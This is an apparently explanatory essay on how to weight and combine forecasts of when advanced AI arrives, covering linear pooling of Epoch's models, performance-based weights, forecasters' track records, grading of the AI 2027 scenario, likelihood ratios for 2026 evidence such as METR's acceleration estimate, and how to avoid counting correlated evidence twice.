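A weight can also reflect how much information a source adds to the others. Suppose three sources estimate the same date, with typical errors of 10 years for A and B and 13 years for C. The people behind A and B have read the same papers, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while C's errors are unrelated to theirs. The weights that minimise the expected squared error are 32% each for A and B, and 36% for C. C gets the largest weight despite being the least accurate because A and B each add little information to the other.

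The ranking of Epoch's sources depends on which of these meanings is used. Epoch's staff thought Cotra's biological anchors model was the most likely to have the right assumptions, giving it 50% on average, compared with 28% for Davidson's semi-informative priors. The Samotsvety team has a very good calibration record, while neither model has a record to judge.

The order changes again if the pool already contains Cotra's personal forecast. She derived it from the biological anchors model with updated inputs, so the model itself adds little. Samotsvety's forecast may also add less than the team's record suggests. Epoch attributes much of the team's latest revision to a shift from "outside-view" models, which rely on base rates, to "inside-view" models, which represent causes of progress such as computing power. Semi-informative priors might then add the most, because it draws on the long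 record of failed attempts to build advanced AI, which the other sources mostly don't use.

Anyone who asks colleagues for weights should say which of these they want. Otherwise one person may lower a source's weight because of its assumptions while another raises it for originality, and the average of their answers will have no clear meaning.

### Eight sets of weights on the same five models

Epoch published each staff member's weights, so we can calculate what each would have concluded alone. The last column is a linear pool of the models' published probabilities for 2050, which were 47% for biological anchors, 11% for semi-informative priors, 25% for brain emulation and 8% for each of the other two.

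| Staff member | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Other three models | Pooled chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 15% | 10% | 38% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% | 8% | 26% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 41% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 14% | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 6 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 35% |
| 7 | 49% | 20% | 31% | 28% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Published average | 50% | 28% | 22% | 29% |
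| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Colleagues in one small organisation looked at the same five models and reached probabilities ranging from 16% to 41%. The gap is wider for 2100, with Respondent 5 at 33% and Respondent 3 at 69%. Respondent 3's median is around 2066, while Respondent 5's probability doesn't reach 50% this century. But for 2030 their probabilities are 5% and 7%, because none of the models has a probability above 8% by then.

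In a linear pool, moving weight from one source to another changes the result by

weight moved × difference between the two probabilities

Moving 10 points of weight from semi-informative priors to biological anchors adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance by 2050, because the two models' estimates differ by 36 points (0.1 × 36 = 3.6). Nearly all the disagreement among the staff comes from the weight they give biological anchors, since the other models mostly cluster around 10%. Dividing the remaining weight differently among those models would usually change the result very little.

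The choice of weights made little difference to the combined result for the judgment-based forecasts. Respondent 3 gave Cotra's personal forecast a weight of 47%, while Respondents 5 and 7 gave it 5%. Yet all eight sets of weights give a combined probability between 54% and 59% by 2050, because the five forecasts ranged only from 40% to 63%. It's worth comparing the lowest and highest forecasts for the year in question before spending time on the weights, because if they are close together, no choice of weights can move the result far.

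Weights also affect how wide the pooled distribution is. The variance of a linear pool has two parts:

pooled variance = weighted average of the sources' own variances + weighted variance of their means

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across the questions they put to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, about half the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Putting all the weight on one typical expert would therefore remove about half the variance and make the distribution about 30% narrower, with no new information to justify the added certainty.

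Epoch noticed that staff who gave a high weight to the biological anchors model also tended to give a high weight to Cotra's own forecast. That is reasonable if they judged the model on its merits, but the weights alone can't show whether they did that or favored sources they already agreed with.

### Equal weights, test questions and past accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model so that analysts wouldn't have to choose the weights themselves. Engineers and risk analysts use it to study such things as dam failures and the spread of volcanic ash. The experts first answer test questions from their own field, usually ten or more, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

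Two scores come out of this. The calibration score compares where the true answers fell with where they should have fallen. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the answers should lie below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above that. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large by bad luck. The informativeness score is higher for experts whose distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to

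calibration score × informativeness score

and drops to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst then combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool.

The calibration score falls steeply when too many answers land in the tails of an expert's ranges. With 20 test questions, an expert with one answer below the 5th percentile, one above the 95th and nine in each middle range scores 1. With two answers in each tail and eight in each middle range, the score is about 0.62. With four in each tail and six in each middle range, it is 0.006. Informativeness rarely differs between experts by more than a small factor, so it can't offset a difference that large, and one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

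Whether performance weights beat equal weights depends on the test. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies and found that performance weights did better in 32 of them, but that test scored the weights on the same questions used to set them. So they also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies on a score combining calibration and informativeness. Their calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weights, but they won because their distributions were much narrower. An earlier, smaller check by Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage for performance weights.

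That is decent evidence for the method when the test questions resemble the real one. Such questions are hard to find for arrival dates. Questions about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues are available, but they can test a formal model only if it predicts those quantities, and nobody has test questions about dates decades away.

Economists have tried for longer to set weights from past accuracy, with discouraging results. James Stock and Mark Watson compared ways of combining forecasts of economic growth in seven countries and found that simple averages usually did at least as well as weights fitted to past performance. They called this the forecast combination puzzle. It seems puzzling because fitting could always produce equal weights if those were best, so fitted weights ought to do no worse.

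The main reason is that weights estimated from a short record often contain large errors. Suppose two sources make independent, unbiased errors, and the second source's errors are typically 25% larger than the first's. Let the first source's average squared error be 1.

| Weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The best possible (61% and 39%) | 0.61 |
| Equal | 0.64 |
| Estimated from results on 10 past questions | 0.66 |

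Equal weights are only slightly less accurate than the best possible weights, and ten questions are too few to estimate weights that do better. If errors are normally distributed, estimated weights need nearly 20 questions to match the accuracy of equal weights, and more if there are five sources.

Equal weights work badly when one source is much less accurate than the others. If the second source's errors were three times as large as the first's, equal weights would give an average squared error of 2.5, much worse than ignoring the second source. So it makes sense to drop clearly bad sources and weight the others nearly equally. A forecaster with strong views about the remaining sources can average their preferred weights with equal ones. Doing this for the two Epoch staff members at the extremes changes their figures from 41% and 16% to 30% and 18%.

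The result of equal weighting depends on what counts as one source. Counting two versions of the biological anchors model separately would raise the equal-weighted chance for 2050 from 20% to 24%. Similarly, a group shouldn't get four times the weight because it publishes four updates a year. Giving each independent line of reasoning an equal share, and dividing that share among the sources that follow it, avoids most of this double counting.

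### The records of AI forecasters

If past accuracy is to count at all, somebody has to measure it. The most careful attempt covers the 2022 forecasting tournament from which Hadshar took her inputs. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how the groups did. On AI, both groups expected much less than happened:

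| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster could turn this table into weights by multiplying the probabilities in each column and comparing the products. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', so someone who began by giving each group a 50% chance of being the reliable source would end up with over 98% on the experts. This calculation assumes the four results are independent, but all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If they are counted as a single typical result, the ratio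 falls to 2.8 and the experts' weight to 74%.

Even 74% looks too high once the other questions are included. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields, which makes them more accurate when those fields advance quickly.

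Taking the median of everybody's forecasts in the tournament improved accuracy over a typical individual by about one standard deviation, more than five times the 0.18 standard deviation gap between the most and least accurate groups. This is another example of the combination puzzle. However, neither individual participants nor their median did better than a formula that extended the existing trend. The institute notes that this was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, it is a reason to keep trend extrapolation in a pool alongside judgment.

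In October 2026 Todd scored how well several groups, and he himself, had forecast the 18 months since early 2025. He judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. He doesn't score company leaders, but says that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done well. Applying the same multiplier of one to three to the leaders' current range of one to four years gives one to 12 years, so even a good record over a few months leaves the arrival date very uncertain.

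Todd's account of his own forecasts is the most useful part. Of his five formal forecasts, three are inside his stated intervals so far and two were much too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He did better than most on METR's 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours for the end of 2026 when the usual answer was 3.

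He gives a specific reason for the slow ones. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or fall back to the older one, and his numbers were often halfway between the two. For example, over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, a doubling time of 7 months gives growth of 8 times, and a doubling time of 4 months gives 38 times. A forecast halfway between them on a log scale is 17 times, which is off by a factor of about two whichever trend holds.

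Choosing a middle value isn't obviously a mistake, since it is a sensible hedge between two equally likely trends for anyone who has to name one number. A distribution with a peak at each trend would have recorded the same beliefs and been less likely to look badly wrong. His two big misses share a cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about his judgment than to two.

People who follow AI closely predicted some of the same things well. At the start of 2025, 421 readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too high on a software benchmark (88% against 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). On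 most questions, between 70% and 87% of the readers' 80% intervals, where they gave them, contained the actual result. The exception was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has a weaker early record. Late in 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That is about five years early, but a reader pointed out that the benchmark has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three. A difference of two problems is little reason to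 give the panel less weight.

### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its own authors to grade it, and they published their method with the result. For each measurable prediction, they estimate how fast reality has moved compared with the scenario. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's figure had risen to between 70% and 90%. Todd considers this one of the most accurate records of anyone he looked at.

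Dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by the relative pace of progress gives a new date. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has coding becoming fully automatic around the start of 2027, about 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the milestone moves to late 2027. At 70% it moves to October 2027, and at 90% to March 2027.

The pace itself depends on weights, however. Averaging by category gave an early grade between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Across these figures, the projected start of full coding automation ranges from May 2027 to April 2028. The group preferred the averages by category, arguing that computing power is less central to the forecast than what AI can do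 with it. That argument is fair, and the choice is more credible because it lowered the group's own grade.

The grades also depend on what progress is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's first published graph, which contained an error. The component for AI's speed-up of research scored worst, at 17%. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this came mostly from a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, and much less from slow growth since. Nobody had measured the initial speed-up, so the grade changed when the graders revised their estimate of it.

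Division also assumes a constant pace. In early 2026 the group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. A constant 65% pace would put the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adjusting for the expected slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

There is little sign that people who predict benchmarks well also predict arrival dates well, so accuracy on benchmarks does not settle the weights. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by 2030, but chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk by 2100.

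Epoch AI points out, in explaining the survey result, that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. In 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued publicly that it will take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so a correct benchmark forecast favors neither of them.

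There are several replies, and they have different force. The weakest is that accuracy is accuracy. Somebody who is careful about one kind of question is probably careful about another, but the tournament gives this little support, at least for risk. (Risk by 2100 depends on a great deal besides the arrival date, so the tournament isn't a direct test for timelines either.)

A better reply is that a poor forecasting record counts only against the reasoning it tested. If someone expects late arrival because they think AI will struggle with hard mathematics for decades, their forecast should lose most of its weight after AI's progress in the last two years. FrontierMath is irrelevant if they expect it because benchmarks leave out the messy parts of real work. The relevant evidence is then revenue, use at work and jobs, and it is mixed. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, faster than almost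 anyone expected, but there have been no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most forecasters predicted.

The grading of *AI 2027* answers part of the objection because it checks a connected scenario that includes revenue and research speed-up as well as test scores. But the predictions that can be checked so far are the ones most forecasters would have found least controversial. Whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2040 depends on whether AI later speeds up its own development as sharply as the scenario supposes, and the grading so far provides little evidence about that.

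The most practical way to test a source before its forecast date is to ask for predictions about what will happen sooner. If those predictions fail, a forecaster can reduce the source's weight while the change still matters. Redwood Research put the chance of Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 coming true at around 6%, and criticized the company for not saying what people should expect to see before then.

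For now, it seems reasonable to double or halve a source's weight relative to the others based on its short-run record, but not to multiply it by 65. For the two sources that gave 2% and 60% for arrival by 2030, the linear pool with equal weights is 31%. Doubling the relative weight of the higher forecast raises the pool to 41%, and halving that weight lowers the pool to 21%.

The direction of forecasters' past errors also matters, and it has varied. An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates that 352 researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey had predicted for 32 milestones, and judged them about right overall. Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue have been too slow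 since 2025, but the evidence doesn't justify adjusting every forecast toward faster progress.

### Who answers and who gains

Who chooses to reply can skew a survey's results. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers in 2022, and 738 (17%) took part. Epoch worried that those with early timelines might be more likely to respond. If 40% of researchers expect HLMI by some date and are twice as likely to respond as the others, they will make up 57% of the respondents. Sending more invitations won't help, since the same people will ignore them. Epoch's staff disagreed about how much weight to give the survey, choosing anywhere from 1% to 18%.

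Selection bias doesn't always make a source inaccurate. The AI Digest's respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they are far from representative of researchers. They still predicted most of the benchmarks well. Their median date for HLMI shows what people with that outlook believe, and it should be labeled that way when it is pooled with other forecasts.

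Company leaders have the clearest incentive to predict early dates, which attract investors and staff. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that this makes their forecasts weak evidence. Other forecasters have incentives too. A research group that warns about AI gets more attention if the danger seems close, while a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer the danger to seem distant. A commentator known for scepticism has a reputation to maintain.

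Discounting for incentives is hard. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents lowered their forecasts for the cybersecurity benchmark because they expected companies to hold back high scores, since strong hacking skills would bring scrutiny. It was their worst miss on the benchmarks. If the size of a bias is roughly known, as with Todd's stretching of leaders' promises, the forecaster should correct the forecast rather than lower the source's weight, which only dilutes the bias. A lower weight makes sense when the bias could be large but its size is unknown.

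Individual reputations are a poor guide to weights because people remember the correct forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* credits Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, with correctly forecasting that no single system would do more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025. But Todd recalls that in July of that year Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction about AI in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Todd thinks Schmidt's prediction has come true. A reader who had seen only one of Marcus's two judgments would give him too much or too little weight.

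People who think advanced AI is a century away, or that the question is too vague to answer, rarely publish a probability for each year, so a collection of published timelines probably leans early. Reweighting those timelines can't fix this, because the missing views aren't among them. The forecaster has to write down what such a person would say, add it as a separate source, and accept that its weight will be a guess.

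## Weighing bullish and bearish evidence without counting it twice

Arguments about timelines often end up as two lists, one of bullish points that favor early arrival and one of bearish points that favor late arrival. These lists can't produce a forecast because they leave out how probable each date was before considering the evidence, and how much better each point fits one date than another.

The forum post *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* comes close to forecasting by counting answers. It picks out five open questions, such as whether better software alone can speed up AI research faster than companies can install new chips. Optimistic answers to three of them put the median arrival date for AGI between 2026 and 2029, and pessimistic answers to any two put it after 2040. These rules give conflicting dates for someone who is optimistic about three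 questions and pessimistic about the other two.

The post also proposes bets whose outcomes would support one side or the other. In one, the fastest training runs of mid-2027 take a quarter of the time that equally large runs took 18 months earlier, even though chip features have not shrunk much. The author would treat this as strong evidence that software is accelerating AI research. A reader pointed out that training runs also get faster when companies build larger clusters of chips. If so, the observation is nearly as likely without the acceleration as with it, and should barely change anyone's forecast.

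### Likelihood ratios

The reader objects that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Updating works in much the same way with more than two hypotheses. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to total 100%.

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster has settled on a definition of AGI and starts with a 25% chance of arrival before 2030, 45% for 2030 to 2045 and 30% for later or never. The forecaster then sees a bullish observation, followed by a bearish one.

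| | Before 2030 | 2030–2045 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Probability of the bullish observation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Forecast after the bullish observation | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| Probability of the bearish observation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Forecast after both | 26% | 53% | 21% |

One observation was bullish and one bearish, but the chance of late arrival still fell from 30% to 21% because the bullish one was stronger evidence. It was three times as probable with arrival before 2030 as with late arrival, while the bearish one was only twice as probable with late arrival as with early. The middle period gained the most probability because it fitted both observations fairly well.

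Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Likelihoods of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 would have moved the forecast exactly as far as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so a very surprising observation can still provide no evidence about the date if it is equally unlikely whatever the date is.

Likelihoods are easier to judge honestly before the news arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that planners could fix in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They would treat either as a reason to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. A forecaster can also write down how likely each trigger is by a given date under each hypothesis.

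### The main evidence of 2026

The year's most startling results came in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. It said Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A newsletter report is weak evidence for such a major claim, though computer checking makes a hidden mistake less likely.

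How expected was this? Todd, as mentioned earlier, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. A probability like that should equal the average of the likelihoods under each hypothesis, weighted by how probable the hypotheses are. With the starting probabilities above, many sets of likelihoods average 7%. Here are two:

| Likelihoods (before 2030, 2030–2045, later or never) | Overall | Chance of arrival before 2030 after the news |
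|---|---|---|
| 16%, 5%, 2.5% | 7% | 57% |
| 10%, 7%, 4.5% | 7% | 36% |

Both forecasters were equally surprised, but only one should now think arrival before 2030 probable, because they had different reasons for thinking AI might arrive late. Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI seems to improve fastest where it gets the most feedback, because developers can train it on work that a computer can check. Someone who expects late arrival because most jobs offer little such feedback should have expected fast progress in mathematics, so the second row fits them. Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics AI does well, since persistence turns up many easy gains in both. If he is right, the first row fits better.

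The roughly 40 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index presumably include mathematics, so a forecaster who has extrapolated the index has already counted some of this progress. Solving open problems goes beyond what the benchmarks measure, so it still justifies adjusting the forecast, though by less than the headlines suggest.

The second bullish observation is METR's November estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

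The acceleration would be unlikely if AI contributed little to research, unless something else caused it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes sceptics who point to Anthropic's heavy redactions and to spending on computing power that is growing even faster than capabilities. Infobae reports METR's own warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Each of these possibilities makes the acceleration more probable even if advanced AI arrives late, and so weakens it as evidence for early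 arrival.

Other facts from the laboratories seem just as impressive but do less to distinguish the hypotheses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of code has become the company's bottleneck. AI companies have worked hardest on coding, so its rapid automation was fairly likely on any view of AGI. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of one such survey. If staff would report large gains whether or not research had sped up much, their reports have a likelihood ratio near 1.

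Until the autumn, bearish forecasters had a good reply to this evidence. Anthropic's August risk report stated that its models had not reached the company's threshold for AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. This was some evidence for later timelines, but not much, because most people who expected AGI in 2029 did not expect AI to have doubled the pace of research by August 2026.

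The reply is now much weaker. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. The bearish claim, "No AI-caused doubling at Anthropic", may still be true in a narrow sense. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, short of a doubling. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" its definition, while METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has. But an AI-caused factor of 1.7 is hardly evidence that advanced AI will arrive late. The claim could stay on a bearish list for months after the measurement behind it had become bullish evidence. When two observations measure the same quantity, the newer and better one should replace the older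 one rather than be weighed against it.

Naam's evidence has changed too. In September, he read OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on real research tasks. In November, with more data, he found that the length of these tasks that AI completes with 80% success had grown between June and October, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Slow growth is weaker bearish evidence than no growth, and it is fairly likely even if AGI is close, provided that staff are giving AI harder tasks. Still, records of real work are among the few kinds of evidence that benchmark trends don't already include, so there is little risk of counting them twice.

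Naam's other well-known figure comes from *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which calculates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is an argument from data people already had, so it can reasonably change the starting probabilities or the likelihoods, but it shouldn't be counted as another observation alongside that data.

The table applies one possible set of ratios to the same starting forecast, on the assumption that it dates from the start of 2026.

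| Observation | Likelihood ratios (before 2030 : 2030–2045 : later or never) | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25%, 45%, 30% |
| Open problems solved in mathematics | 2 : 1.5 : 1 | 34%, 46%, 20% |
| Anthropic's pace nearly doubled | 3 : 2 : 1 | 48%, 43%, 10% |
| Slow growth on OpenAI's real tasks | 4 : 5 : 6 | 41%, 46%, 12% |

Reasonable people will choose other ratios. Someone who suspects that METR's result has causes other than AI might use 1.5 : 1.25 : 1 in the third row, and would get 33% before 2030 instead of 41%. Readers can use the calculation to trace that difference to a specific judgment, which they couldn't do with the lists.

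### Using the same evidence again

Suppose the forecaster in the first example hears the bullish observation a second time and treats it as new. Multiplying by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 again raises the chance of arrival before 2030 from 38% to 52%. Doing so a third time raises it to 63% and lowers the chance of late arrival to 3%.

People rarely count evidence twice knowingly, but the same evidence tends to reappear in a different form. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR later published a figure of 1.9. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Someone who updated on both figures as if they were separate discoveries used most of the same scores twice.

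The way out is to ask how probable the second observation was, given both the hypothesis and the first observation:

new probability ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(first | hypothesis) × P(second | hypothesis and first)

Anyone who had seen the first figure, 1.7, should have expected the second to be near 1.9, whatever they thought about arrival dates. If the likelihoods for the second figure, given the first, are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from 38% to 43%. These likelihoods reflect only what is new in the second report, which here is the extra models and an outside organisation's check.

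People reacted differently to METR's report because they had started with different expectations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor changes to his forecast because he had already believed the companies' own accounts, including an estimate six weeks earlier of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a large revision was right for him, but thezvi would have been counting the same evidence twice if he had made one.

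Some evidence gets counted twice because one event has several visible effects. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized 8,400% over five and a half months, and that renting a 2022 Nvidia chip cost 50% more than in December 2025. He also recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and two months later was calling them powerful alien tools. All three changes were likely once coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, regardless of when AGI arrives, so treating them as separate bullish points from business, hardware and expert opinion would count the same improvement more than once.

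A shared chart has a similar effect. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, in which a forecaster revises after new results, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for a recent time horizon on METR's chart, a range of 3.6 doublings. A measurement this uncertain does little to distinguish a doubling time of 4 months from one of 7. If the horizon a year earlier is known exactly, the faster trend predicts 3 doublings over the year and the slower one predicts 1.7. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale, a measurement exactly on the faster prediction is only 2.6 times as probable under the faster trend as under the slower one.

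Three models in a row with such results would give a ratio of almost 18 if their errors were independent. The forum comment *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* explains why they aren't. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if the mix of tasks suits one new model, it probably suits the next ones too.

Forecasters then pass the evidence to each other. In November, thezvi listed the AI Futures Project, Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano among those who had revised their timelines. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and his group called the METR report the "single biggest source" behind its new forecasts.

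Averaging such forecasts doesn't count the report twice. If three people start at 25% and all correctly move to 38%, their average is still 38%. The report is overcounted if the person pooling the forecasts also updates on it, which gives 52%, or treats the three revisions as separate evidence, which gives 63%. Press coverage adds more apparent confirmation. KSL ran largely the same article as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). ETV Bharat also includes a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but METR worked from data his company had supplied.

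Forecasting platforms also draw on expert opinion. A reader of Epoch's 2023 review of timelines commented that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken into account the other models it listed, most notably biological anchors, and that Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other through conversation. The reader called this an echo chamber and gave much more weight to the semi-informative priors model, which draws on different evidence.

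Pooling a trend with a survey that it influenced gives the trend more weight than the forecaster intended. Suppose a trend points to 2030, and a panel that would have answered 2060 moves a third of the way towards the trend after seeing it, to 2050. Averaging 2030 and 2050 equally gives 2040, which is the same as giving the trend a weight of two-thirds and the panel's original view one-third.

Dates help to rule out double counting. The researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey answered in December 2024, three months before METR published its first time-horizon chart, so that chart can't have influenced them. But they had seen the products and benchmark results of the previous two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists answered in the spring of 2026 and could have seen the chart.

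### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated estimates are worth. If n sources are equally accurate and each pair of them has errors with correlation r, the average of all n is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average. With independent errors, averaging n sources divides the variance of one source by n. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

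| Sources | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the correlation r between sources' errors is 0.5, ten sources count as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can never bring the total above 2. Ninety more forecasters who read the same charts would add less than 0.2. One equally accurate source whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a full 1, provided the weights reflect its independence. Looking for such a source is therefore a much better use of time than collecting another dozen timelines from the same circle.

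Nobody can measure r for forecasts of when advanced AI arrives, because the answer isn't known yet. A forecaster can guess it by estimating what share of the variance in the sources' likely errors comes from something they all have in common, such as the belief that benchmark progress will carry over to real work. If the share is half, r is 0.5. For sources that all extrapolate the same benchmarks, 0.5 seems more likely to be too low than too high.

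### Two claims of independent agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. In August 2026 he wrote that he was struck that all three gave basically the same answer "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, so the agreement is more interesting than if he had adjusted them until the dates matched.

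But the three methods differ only in how they set the amount of progress required. The same model determines how quickly AI makes that progress, and one person chose all the inputs. If the model has the pace of progress wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction and still agree with each other.

Suppose the three methods share an error of typically 12 months, and each also has an independent error of typically 8 months. The correlation between methods is then 0.69, and the three count as about 1.3 independent ones. Averaging them reduces the typical error from 14.4 months to 12.9, whereas averaging three fully independent methods would reduce it to 8.3. The gaps between the three dates depend only on the 8-month errors, so close agreement is no evidence about the size of the shared error.

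The agreement among Kokotajlo's estimates still made it less likely that he had badly misjudged one of the three thresholds, and he became slightly more confident as a result. He also noted that scaling the dates in *AI 2027* to the observed pace of progress gave a similar answer. However, that scenario was partly his own work, and its grade rests on some of the same quantities, including time horizons and AI's speed-up of research. By November, progress had accelerated in a way that he had given about a 4% chance. The agreement in August had not protected his forecast against this, because all the methods used the pace of progress as an input.

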